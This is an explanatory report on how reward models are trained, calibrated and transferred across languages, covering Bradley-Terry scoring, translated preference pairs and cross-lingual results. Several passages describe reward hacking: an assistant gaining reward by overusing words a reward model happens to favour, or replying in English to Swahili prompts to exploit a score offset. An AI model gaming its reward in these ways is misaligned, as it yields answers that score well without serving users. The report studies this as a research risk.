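# Reward model reliability and calibration outside English

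## What a reward model does and what can fail in another language

A reward model is a program that reads a request and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, with a small scoring part added. Developers use the scores to train assistants, filter their output and compare one assistant with another, because people can't grade that many answers. Most reward models were trained on judgments of English text, but the assistants they help train are used in a hundred or more languages. A score fitted to English may mean something different, or very little, when the answer is in Swahili. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tried about two dozen reward models on a test translated into 23 languages, and every model did worse on average than in English.

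### From a preference pair to a score

Training starts from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. A prompt in the English test set from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen answer says it is acute and scalene. One of the rejected answers says that 80° is greater than 90° and calls the triangle obtuse.

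Usually, an annotator reads the prompt and both answers and marks the better one. This is easy for mathematics, but people often disagree about answers to ordinary requests. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time on English summaries, 67% on Spanish ones, and 63 to 66% in two sets of dialogue judgments, where coin flips would give 50%. Developers also use other models for much of the labelling. One of the two datasets on which Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

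To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

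loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by the same margin. Papers write the loss in several equivalent ways (Malik and colleagues use log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))). Some misprint it, so it is worth checking that the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. A model that already ranks all its training pairs correctly can still lower the loss by widening the margins, which is one way it can become overconfident.

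The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the result as an absolute measuring device. The scores are not absolute because adding 5 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, a property that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls invariance to additive shifts. The added constant can even differ between prompts, since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. So if each training pair stays within one language, nothing in the loss ties the level of scores in Hindi to the level in English.

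### Three kinds of reward model

The standard reward model is a classifier that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train reasoning models, added a linear predictor on top of the last hidden layer of a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained the resulting model with the Bradley-Terry loss in one pass over human preference pairs. Scoring an answer takes one run of the network.

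Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate scorer and trains the assistant itself on preference pairs. A reward is still there implicitly, and *RE-PO* (2025) writes it out:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned assistant gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the model before tuning, and β is a fixed constant. An answer has a high implicit reward if tuning made it more likely. Applying σ to the difference between two such rewards gives the Bradley-Terry formula. But in a language that the starting model writes badly, both probabilities are unreliable, and so is their ratio.

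An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or rate answers. Developers can also train a model specifically for this work. The generative model in *GRAM* (2025) reads the prompt and both answers, then predicts a label such as "A". The probability of that label serves as the preference probability. Other judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, or grade each answer alone. The format matters, so Malik and colleagues ran every judge in two ways, choosing among four answers and rating each separately, and reported the better result. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar scorer with a generative one. This report uses "evaluator" for both reward models and judges where the difference is unimportant.

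### Where the scores go

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found that the models' accuracy on their test correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Test accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting assistant less well here. In training runs with 17 reward models, test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good assistants, while a reward model built from a different model family than the assistant could produce much worse results despite a top test score. A reward model therefore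 needs to be accurate in a language, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee good training results.

Developers also use scores to build new preference pairs, with a high-scoring answer as the chosen one and a low-scoring answer as the rejected one. They filter training data or finished outputs the same way, keeping only those that score above a cut-off. Finally, evaluators rank whole systems. Wu and colleagues had two large models compare an assistant's answers from before and after tuning and counted how often the tuned version won, with 50% meaning no improvement.

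### Order, scale and confidence

These uses lean on different properties of the scores, and each property can break in a new language while the others hold.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the evaluator ranks the answers. The usual measure of ranking is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the evaluator ranks the better answer first. Random guessing gives 50%, or 25% in a test with one good answer among four.

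A score cut-off also needs a common scale across languages. Suppose a reward model scores every Swahili answer 3 points lower than the same answer in English. A developer who releases only answers scoring above 0 will reject good Swahili answers while releasing the equivalent English ones. Pairwise accuracy cannot detect this shift, or language offset, because each Swahili pair keeps its order and margin. The offset does not harm reinforcement learning if it depends only on the prompt, because it then changes the reward for every possible answer by the same amount. If it depends on the language of the answer, the assistant can gain reward by replying to a Swahili question in English.

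A reward model's confidence can be wrong even when its ranking and average score are unaffected. If its Swahili scores were spread three times as far from their average, a margin of 1 would become 3 and the predicted probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.95, although the model would rank no better than before. Conversely, a model that gives every pair a margin near 0 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless.

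Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. For a pair, the confidence is the probability of the answer that the evaluator prefers, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. The human disagreement described above limits how high it should go: where annotators agree only two times in three, an evaluator that routinely states 95% is overstating its case, unless someone has cleaned the labels. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort n judgments into bins of similar confidence, with n_b judgments in bin b, and compute

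ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in b − average confidence in b |.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that, on an English test, an untuned 32-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70%. The best reward model trained from it had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 91%. But calibration does not always improve with accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration grew in modern networks even as their error rates fell.

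AUROC instead measures how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Say an evaluator is right on two pairs, with margins of 3 and 1, and wrong on two others, with margins of 2 and 0.5. The right judgment has the larger margin in three of the four possible matchups between a right and a wrong judgment, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC matters to anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a human reader.

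Temperature scaling is the simplest fix for miscalibration. It divides the margin by one fitted number T, so that the probability becomes σ(margin / T). A T above 1 lowers confidence toward 0.5. Because T is positive, scaling never reverses a ranking, and within a single language it doesn't change AUROC. Fitting T requires labelled pairs that are kept out of the final test. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) used 11,026 pairs to fit T for each reward model and 11,535 others to check it. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a similar correction, with a slope and an intercept, on half of an English test and reached an ECE of 2.8% on the other half. That is a very good result, but the fitting and testing were both in English.

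### A worked example

In this invented example, a reward model trained on English preferences scores 1,000 pairs of answers in Yoruba, and every margin is exactly 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its confidence in each choice is 73%. Yoruba speakers check the pairs and find that it picked the better answer in 620 of them, so it is overconfident by 11 points. All the pairs fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 11 points.

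Correcting this requires the T for which σ(1/T) = 0.62, so 1/T = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49 and T ≈ 2.04. The model's predicted probability is now 62%, which matches its accuracy, but it still scores the worse answer higher 380 times.

A developer might add 1,000 English pairs to the Yoruba pairs, also with margins of 1, of which the model ranks 73% correctly. Average accuracy is then 67.5%, and fitting a single temperature to the whole batch gives T ≈ 1.37 and an ECE of zero. But the model is 5.5 points underconfident in English and 5.5 points overconfident in Yoruba, and the two errors cancel because all the pairs fall in the same bin. Separate temperatures would remove both errors. They would also raise AUROC over the mixed batch from 0.50 to about 0.56, because confidence would be lower in Yoruba, where the model is less accurate. However, fitting a separate temperature for Yoruba requires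 labelled Yoruba pairs.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. The usual yardstick is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages which, by its own figure, supplied training data to 64% of large language models. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list page shares from a 2026 crawl beside approximate numbers of speakers:

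| Language | Share of pages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | over 1.5 billion |
| German | 5.98% | 135 million |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 million |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 85 million |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 13 million |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.35 million |

German has about 1.6 times as many speakers as Tamil but about 120 times as many pages. The page counts come from an automatic language detector, which Burkert and colleagues caution probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

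There is no agreed cut-off for calling a language low-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) classifies languages by their share of pages: high-resource above 1%, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. By this measure, Swahili, Tamil and Urdu are low and Hindi is medium. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also uses a 0.1% threshold but counts websites, which makes Hindi low at 0.04%, despite its 350 million native speakers. Burkert and colleagues also consider other signals, and put Arabic in their top tier because the leading laboratories invest in it. Two papers that report results "for low-resource languages" may therefore be studying quite different languages.

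The amount of available text also varies widely within the low group. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gathered about 2.9 billion tokens (word pieces) of Swahili from three web collections, but only about 258 million of Yoruba, which has some 46 million speakers according to *AfrIFact* (2026). The text is often worse, too. *Lost in Translation* (2023) notes that web data in these languages more often consists of pornography or nonsense, and that the clean part draws heavily on Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records.

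A reward model inherits all this from the language model it is built on. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's page share. The same models were far worse at spotting grammatical errors, mostly because they accepted faulty sentences. Linguists had chosen those sentences to fool models, so the models should do better on everyday text. But an evaluator with this weakness will fail to mark down an answer that a native speaker would find ungrammatical.

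Preference pairs are even scarcer than plain text because someone has to judge them. OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, spans many languages, but Wu and colleagues found so little data in most of them that they used only English, Spanish and Russian.

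## Preference data made by translation

Most preference pairs outside English started as English pairs that a developer ran through a translator. The main reason is cost. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) needed more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to label 40,476 pairs, with three to five opinions on each pair. Of the eight earlier general-purpose datasets in its comparison, only OpenAssistant covers more than one language. Translation is much cheaper because the developer reuses the English labels, assuming that if the first answer was better in English, its translation is better too. How safe that assumption is depends on what made the first answer better.

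### The usual recipe

The first step is to choose English pairs. For *Dicta-LM 3.0*, a family of Hebrew models, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) started with a public mixture of close to 300,000 preference pairs, removed those that weren't in English and sampled 150,000 of the rest. Some material makes no sense after translation. For an earlier stage of training, they dropped conversations in which a user asks for an English text to be translated into Hebrew, because both texts would become the same Hebrew. They also left one dataset untranslated because it contained instructions such as answering in capital letters, which Hebrew doesn't have.

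Next, a translator converts the prompt and both answers. Conventional systems often damage text that should stay unchanged, such as computer code, formulas or web addresses. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B, with a list of things to leave alone. They gave it each prompt or answer whole so that the Hindi would be coherent across sentences. Harmful requests made up about 5% of the data, and an assistant needs such examples to learn to decline them. Language models tend to refuse to translate these requests, so a classifier picked them out and Google Cloud Translation translated them.

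Paul and colleagues then had another language model grade each Hindi text against its English source, from 1 to 5, for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and kept only texts with full marks. A second round of grading checked whether each Hindi answer still fitted its prompt. Filtering reduced 200,000 preference examples to 100,000, or to 80,000 in a version that Google's system had translated. Both checks assess each answer separately, so a pair can pass even if translation has removed the difference between its two answers.

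Both teams mixed the translations with English pairs. The Dicta-LM mix is half English and half Hebrew, with the translations done by the project's own 24-billion-parameter base model. For a 15% sample of the data, Shmidman and colleagues also generated a new answer with their own assistant and asked GPT-4o whether the new answer was better than the original preferred one. They added a few thousand pairs to teach particular habits, such as replying in Hebrew after reading search results in English. The final set had 260,000 examples. Both projects then trained their assistants with DPO, though the same pairs could also train a separate reward model.

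### What the choices change

Paul and colleagues compared several versions of their data on a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model. Most comparisons concern supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. With 20,000 to 100,000 filtered Hindi examples alongside 200,000 English ones, selective translation beat Google's system on all four Hindi tests at every size, though some leads were tiny. Its largest lead in school mathematics came at 60,000 examples, where the model solved 42.2% of problems, against 38.4% with Google's translations. However, with all 200,000 Hindi examples, unfiltered, Google's translations did better on three of the four tests. Results after DPO were also mixed, so the evidence for selective translation comes mainly from the smaller runs before DPO.

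Filtering made little difference. With DPO included, the model trained on selectively translated data scored 43.4% in mathematics with filtering and 44.3% without. Its conversation score rose from 4.51 to 4.97 out of 10 with filtering, but that test had only 40 prompts. The benefit of filtering is that training takes less compute because it uses half the data.

English examples helped most when Hindi ones were few. A model trained on 20,000 Hindi examples alone solved 29.5% of the mathematics problems, and adding 200,000 English examples raised this to 38.7%. With 100,000 Hindi examples, adding English raised the score only from 39.0% to 40.9%. Part of the first gain may come from having eleven times as much data. Paul and colleagues tested the English share only in supervised fine-tuning. The Dicta-LM project compared finished models rather than data mixes, so it doesn't show whether using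 half Hebrew data was a good choice.

The clearest warning about low-resource languages comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*. They took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, an English collection with labels from GPT-4, and had the model gpt-5-chat translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They used 90% of the pairs for training. Their baseline was ordinary DPO on the English and translated pairs together. Their own method also shows the model the English versions of both answers for each prompt in the target language, and trains it towards this order:

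good answer in the target language > good answer in English > bad answer in the target language > bad answer in English.

Each of the six possible pairs i, j, with i ranked above j, adds a Bradley-Terry loss with a weight:

Δ_ij · log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

Here s is the implicit DPO reward, and the weight Δ_ij depends on how far apart the two answers should be and where the model currently ranks them. A further term raises the probability of the good answer in the target language.

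The table gives the preference-tuned model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, against a version with supervised fine-tuning only. A win rate below 50% means that preference tuning made the model worse.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, ranking | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 59.2 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
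| Korean | 65.0 | 68.5 | 51.5 | 62.9 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 61.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.8 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 48.7 |

Ordinary DPO on translated pairs improved results in the three better-resourced languages and worsened them in Swahili and Bengali. Both methods used the same pairs, so bad translation alone can't explain the harm. Lee and colleagues argue that the models' weak grasp of the two languages makes training unstable and that the English answers steady it. The English answers weren't always enough, since an older model, Llama 2 7B, stayed below 50 in both languages with either method. The evaluation may also have failed to penalize Swahili that sounds translated, because the model that translated the training pairs also judged the results, on test questions that were themselves translations.

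### What survives translation

A preference label records a difference between two answers. A competent translator will keep the correct answer to a geometry question correct, as with the triangle problem in RewardBench 2. The argument against translated pairs is that translation may not preserve other reasons for preferring an answer, such as style. If one English answer is graceful and the other clumsy, a single translator writing both Hindi versions in its own style may remove the clumsiness or make both equally stiff.

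After translation, a label can even be the reverse of what readers prefer. Suppose an annotator's preference depends on content plus manner, and the first answer is 1 point worse in content but 2 points better in manner, so the annotator prefers it. If translation into Hindi removes the difference in manner, a Hindi reader will prefer the second answer, but the label will still favour the first.

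Translated preference labels also miss differences that were never in the English data. English has one word for "you", so English annotators never marked an answer down for confusing the familiar and polite forms that a Hindi speaker has to choose between. The labels can also miss whether advice suits the reader's country. If both answers in a pair tell the reader to call 911, a model can't learn from that pair that this is bad advice in Kenya.

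There is good evidence that translation affects how fluent a text is. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained two Norwegian assistants from the same base model. One imitated machine-translated answers, while the other wrote its own answers to translated prompts and received rewards from an LLM judge. Five native speakers compared the results for fluency, and the assistant that learned from its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so imitating translations did not always make the answers noticeably less fluent. The effect also depended on the translation model. On an automatic fluency measure, the assistant that imitated translations scored 86 out of 100 with the best translation model and 68 with a small, older one.

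Translation can also change tone. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied praise and disagreement in chatbot answers in five languages. The lead annotator labelled the answers from machine translations into English, and two native speakers of each language then revised the labels against the original text. Both German speakers rejected some of the "praise" labels, for example on "praxisnah", which had been translated as "practical". Whether an answer seemed to flatter the user therefore depended partly on the translation. Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), bilingual annotators compared translations from a method built to keep style with translations from a plain instruction to preserve it. They preferred the method's translations 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality, which suggests that the plain instruction lost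 some of the original style.

Translated pairs still carry a useful signal, since DPO helped Lee and colleagues' models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. Samuel and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about fluency. They trained Norwegian assistants with eight different judges, whose fluency scores ranged from 39 to 84, yet all eight assistants scored between 92 and 94. If an assistant already writes well and learns only from its own answers, the reward doesn't have to measure fluency. But their base model had extra training on Norwegian text, and low-resource languages lack the text for that. The experiment also didn't test politeness or local fit.

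The argument is plausible and partly supported, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would be to translate English response pairs that annotators had chosen between based on manner, then ask native speakers of the target language to choose again.

### Allowing for noisy pairs

If some translated labels are wrong and many differences are faint, a developer may want a loss that doesn't trust every pair equally. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, modified DPO for this purpose. They object that DPO considers only the difference between two rewards, so that rewards of 5 and 4 count the same as 1.2 and 0.2. Differences also depend on how a language splits into tokens. If a sentence needs twice as many tokens in Nepali as in English, its log-probability may be about twice as large in size, and so may the difference between two answers. The ratio of the two log-probabilities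 would stay the same. CAPO therefore adds that ratio:

loss = −log σ( β[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] + α · log π(y_w|x) / log π(y_l|x) ).

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, β is 0.1 and α is 2. Unlike DPO, the formula has no reference model. The ratio is inside σ, so it shifts the margin rather than multiplying the loss.

Pokharel and colleagues say the ratio grows when the model clearly favours the preferred answer, but in the printed formula it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8; if the values are swapped, it is 1.25. The loss is then 0.07 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.20 for the misranked one, compared with 0.31 and 1.31 without the extra term. In this example, the term mostly just adds about 2 inside σ, which weakens the training signal from every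 pair, including the misranked ones. This may well help when labels are noisy, but the paper describes a different mechanism.

Each prompt in the training data asks for a translation from English. The rejected answer is raw machine output, and the preferred answer is the same text after a human editor corrected it, so these were also not translated preferences in the usual sense. The data contain 800 such pairs, 100 for each of eight target languages. In one German pair, the machine left the English word "Turncoat" untranslated, and the editor changed it to "Verräter". In another, which the paper prints as a sample, the two versions are identical, so there is no preference to learn.

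Pokharel and colleagues measured how often the tuned model gave the preferred text in held-out pairs the higher probability. On this measure, CAPO beat DPO by 16% on average and a DPO variant with an added likelihood term by 33%. The effect on ordinary conversation was smaller. Across seven languages, an LLM judge gave CAPO an average of 7.40 out of 10, against 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the untuned model, and in German the untuned model beat both CAPO and DPO. None of the languages was low-resource, so it is unclear whether CAPO would prevent the kind of collapse that Lee and colleagues saw in Swahili.

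### Pairs that begin in the target language

Human corrections avoid the single-translator problem, since the original and corrected texts differ exactly where a speaker of the target language saw something wrong. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used such corrections in *TOWER+* to train models for translation and general chat in 22 languages. Professional linguists edited the output of an earlier Tower model, and the edited version became the preferred answer. The linguists had also chosen directly between rival translations. These human preferences only concern translation, however. For general requests, the reward model INF-ORM picked the best and worst answers, and according to Wang and colleagues, its preference data contain only English prompts.

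In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and kept English as a seventh language. The assistant wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. As the rejected one, they used the answer that scored closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work on English had found this better than using the lowest-scoring answer.

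DPO on these pairs matched or improved the average score of a 9-billion-parameter model in six of the seven languages, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model in four. Most changes were around a point or less. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers from all the languages lowered scores everywhere, by up to 11.3 points. The benefit of DPO mostly disappeared when the larger model trained on the smaller one's answers instead of its own.

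Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward gap between two answers stays informative when translation adds noise to both. Their evidence is that DPO with translated prompts beat DPO with English prompts in four of six languages, whereas supervised fine-tuning did worse with translated data in five of six. But in the DPO runs, only the prompts were translated, and the model wrote both answers in the target language. The result therefore supports translating prompts but provides little evidence about translating answers. The study also had no human evaluation, so nobody checked whether an English-trained scorer rewards answers that are polite by Danish standards.

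HelpSteer3-Preference contains human judgments of answers that 17 models wrote in the user's language. Annotators had to be fluent in that language and were instructed to penalise replies in the wrong one. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Wang and colleagues measured it after keeping only the three most similar judgments on each pair and removing pairs with large disagreements. Only 8,063 of the 40,476 pairs are multilingual. Of those, 30.2% are in Chinese and 2.1% (about 170 pairs) are in Indonesian.

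A reward model trained on only the multilingual pairs scored 82.4% on one English test, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the English and coding pairs. It was also much less biased toward long answers. When the right answer was short and the wrong one long, it chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the other model. Yet the other model produced the better assistant on all three English benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used. These results don't show how well the multilingual pairs teach a model to judge Korean or Polish.

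| Source | Languages besides English | Low-resource among them | What decides the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Hindi | Hindi, in their view | Labels on English pairs |
| Shmidman and colleagues | Hebrew | Hebrew, in their view | Mostly labels on English pairs |
| Lee and colleagues | Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili, Bengali | Swahili, Bengali | Labels on English pairs |
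| Pokharel and colleagues | Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | None | Human editors |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six European languages, plus Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh in separate runs | The last four | English-trained reward model |
| Rei and colleagues | 22 supported in all | Left mostly to future work | Linguists for translation, mainly a reward model otherwise |
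| Wang and colleagues | 13 widely used languages | None | Human annotators |

Some of these languages have more data than the label "low-resource" suggests. Shmidman and colleagues had about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew for their base models, over thirty times what the AfriqueLLM project gathered for Swahili. LLM judges rated Zhang and colleagues' separate runs above the base model in all four smaller languages, but all four use the Latin script. For Swahili and Bengali, the only preference pairs in the table are translations from English.

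## Training a reward model in one language and using it in another

A developer who has English preference pairs and wants a better Spanish assistant can train a reward model on the English pairs and use it to score Spanish answers, without translating the pairs. English is then the source language and Spanish the target language. This can work because the reward model is built on a language model trained on text in both languages, so what it learns about good answers in English may also apply in Spanish. Only the reward model changes language, since the assistant is still trained in Spanish. Whether an assistant tuned in English also improves in Spanish is a separate question.

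Two papers from 2024 are the main evidence for this approach. Wu and colleagues (April) tested it on summaries and conversations. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, October) compared English preference data with machine translations of the same data.

### Summaries and conversations

For summaries, Wu and colleagues used Seahorse, a collection of human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained one reward model per language to predict whether a rater would call a summary good or bad. English had 14,031 training ratings, and the other languages had between 7,679 and 8,741 each. For conversations, they used OpenAssistant's preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian. The models were small by today's standards. The ones for summaries had 3.7 billion parameters.

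In each target language, they first fine-tuned an assistant on example answers in that language. They then applied every reward model to it through best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 in most runs, and through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was ineffective for conversations, so they concentrated on best-of-n for those. They measured the win rate against the fine-tuned assistant without a reward model. Two large models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, judged all the combinations. Native or advanced speakers judged the English and Spanish ones, with 250 comparisons per combination for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n.

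The human judges gave these win rates for summaries:

| Reward model's language | English, best-of-n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
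| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

All 20 combinations with a foreign reward model scored above 50%, though two only barely, which is good evidence that transfer works for summaries in these languages. The evidence that a foreign reward model can beat a native one is weaker. The foreign model won in eight of ten cases with reinforcement learning, but in only three with best-of-n, and there by at most 1.7 points. The sampling error is about ±6 points with 250 comparisons and nearly ±10 with 100, so any single lead could be chance.

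Results for conversations were less consistent. The paper's headline figure, that people preferred the tuned answers over 70% of the time, comes only from applying a Spanish reward model to English conversations, which scored 71.4%. The English reward model scored 67.6% on the same task. Developers usually need to transfer in the opposite direction, from English. On Spanish conversations, the English reward model scored only 52.0%, compared with 56.4% for the Spanish one.

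The model judges' ratings differed from people's in both transfer directions. The Spanish reward model's win rate on English conversations was 59.1% when judged by PaLM-2-L and 50.7% when judged by GPT-4. The English reward model's win rates on Spanish conversations were 65.0% and 58.0%, respectively. The English reward model also picked the better Spanish answer in 68.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 68.1% for a simple length-based rule. The reward models did not just follow length, but they were not much more accurate than the length rule.

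The approach also depends on having decent example answers in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced these with machine translations, best-of-n results for summaries got much worse, partly because the translated examples came from different kinds of text. Reinforcement learning was less affected. With translated examples and an English reward model, it still beat the ordinary fine-tuned assistant in four of five languages, but its win rate in German was only 28.8%.

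### Direct transfer or translated training data

An alternative to direct transfer is to translate the source-language ratings and train a new reward model in the target language. Wu and colleagues tried this on the summarization task, using Google Translate. Across all 30 pairs of different source and target languages, the average win rate was 58.8% for direct transfer and 57.5% for translated training data. These win rates are based on PaLM-2-L's judgments, with no human check.

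Most of direct transfer's lead over translated data comes from English. With English as the source, direct transfer averaged 64.7% across the five target languages, and translated data averaged 58.7%. Without the English pairings, the difference falls below half a point. With Russian as the source, translated data did better, at 56.0% against 53.8%.

A six-point lead from English is still useful, because most developers have English data. Direct transfer also requires less training, since one reward model can serve every target language. But the average does not show that direct transfer is better in general.

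### Why a foreign reward model might do better

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model is harder to exploit when it was trained in a different language from the assistant's. If a Spanish reward model has accidentally learned to associate certain Spanish words with high ratings, a Spanish assistant can gain reward by using those words more often, even if its summaries don't improve (reward hacking). An English reward model also learns accidental associations, but they involve English words that a Spanish assistant rarely writes.

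A less accurate reward model could produce a better assistant, and something similar happened with German summaries. The German reward model matched 71.0% of the human ratings, and the English one matched only 62.2%. But when PaLM-2-L judged the summaries each model selected, the English model's selections had a win rate of 56.4%, compared with 52.3% for the German model's.

To test the idea, they measured how well word counts alone could predict a reward model's scores. They fitted a linear regression that gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up, ignoring word order. The result is summarized by

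R² = 1 − (variation in scores that the regression fails to predict) / (total variation in scores).

An R² of 1 would mean that the reward model behaves exactly like a list of words with points attached. The average R² was 0.65 when reward models scored text in the language they were trained in and 0.63 when they scored text in another.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but it's tiny. A high R² also doesn't prove that a reward model is easy to exploit, because good summaries may really use different words from bad ones. The human results are somewhat better evidence. Native reward models fell behind more often with reinforcement learning than with choosing among 64 answers, and reinforcement learning gives an assistant many more chances to find and exploit a flaw. The differences were small even with reinforcement learning.

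Exploitation also can't explain why some foreign reward models did so much better than others. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, under best-of-n the English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages, while the Russian reward model lost to the native one in every language other than Russian. English had the most ratings, and Wu and colleagues suggest that its raters may also have been better. They also compared the languages on 123 features of grammar and sound, but similarity on these features didn't reliably predict which pairings would work. Combining English and German ratings in one reward model gave no clear gain over English alone.

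### English preferences against their translations

Hong and colleagues varied only the language of the preference data. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Over half of the pool they drew the pairs from came from a dataset labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM, so many of the labels were not human. They trained a separate reward model on each language's version, using two 3-billion-parameter base models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They tested the models on RewardBench, an English collection of preference pairs, translated into the four languages.

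The table shows average accuracy over the test's four categories. It includes a larger Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, whose results are in the paper's appendix.

| Test language | Llama 3B, target-trained | Llama 3B, English-trained | Qwen 3B, target-trained | Qwen 3B, English-trained | Qwen 7B, target-trained | Qwen 7B, English-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
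| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

At 3 billion parameters, the English-trained model had the higher average in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points, but results varied widely by category. In Chinese, the English-trained models led by 26.7 and 16.9 points on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and programming, but trailed by 14.0 and 11.1 points on ordinary chat, where their accuracies were only 54.7% and 58.7%. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained models would have the higher average in Chinese with both base models.

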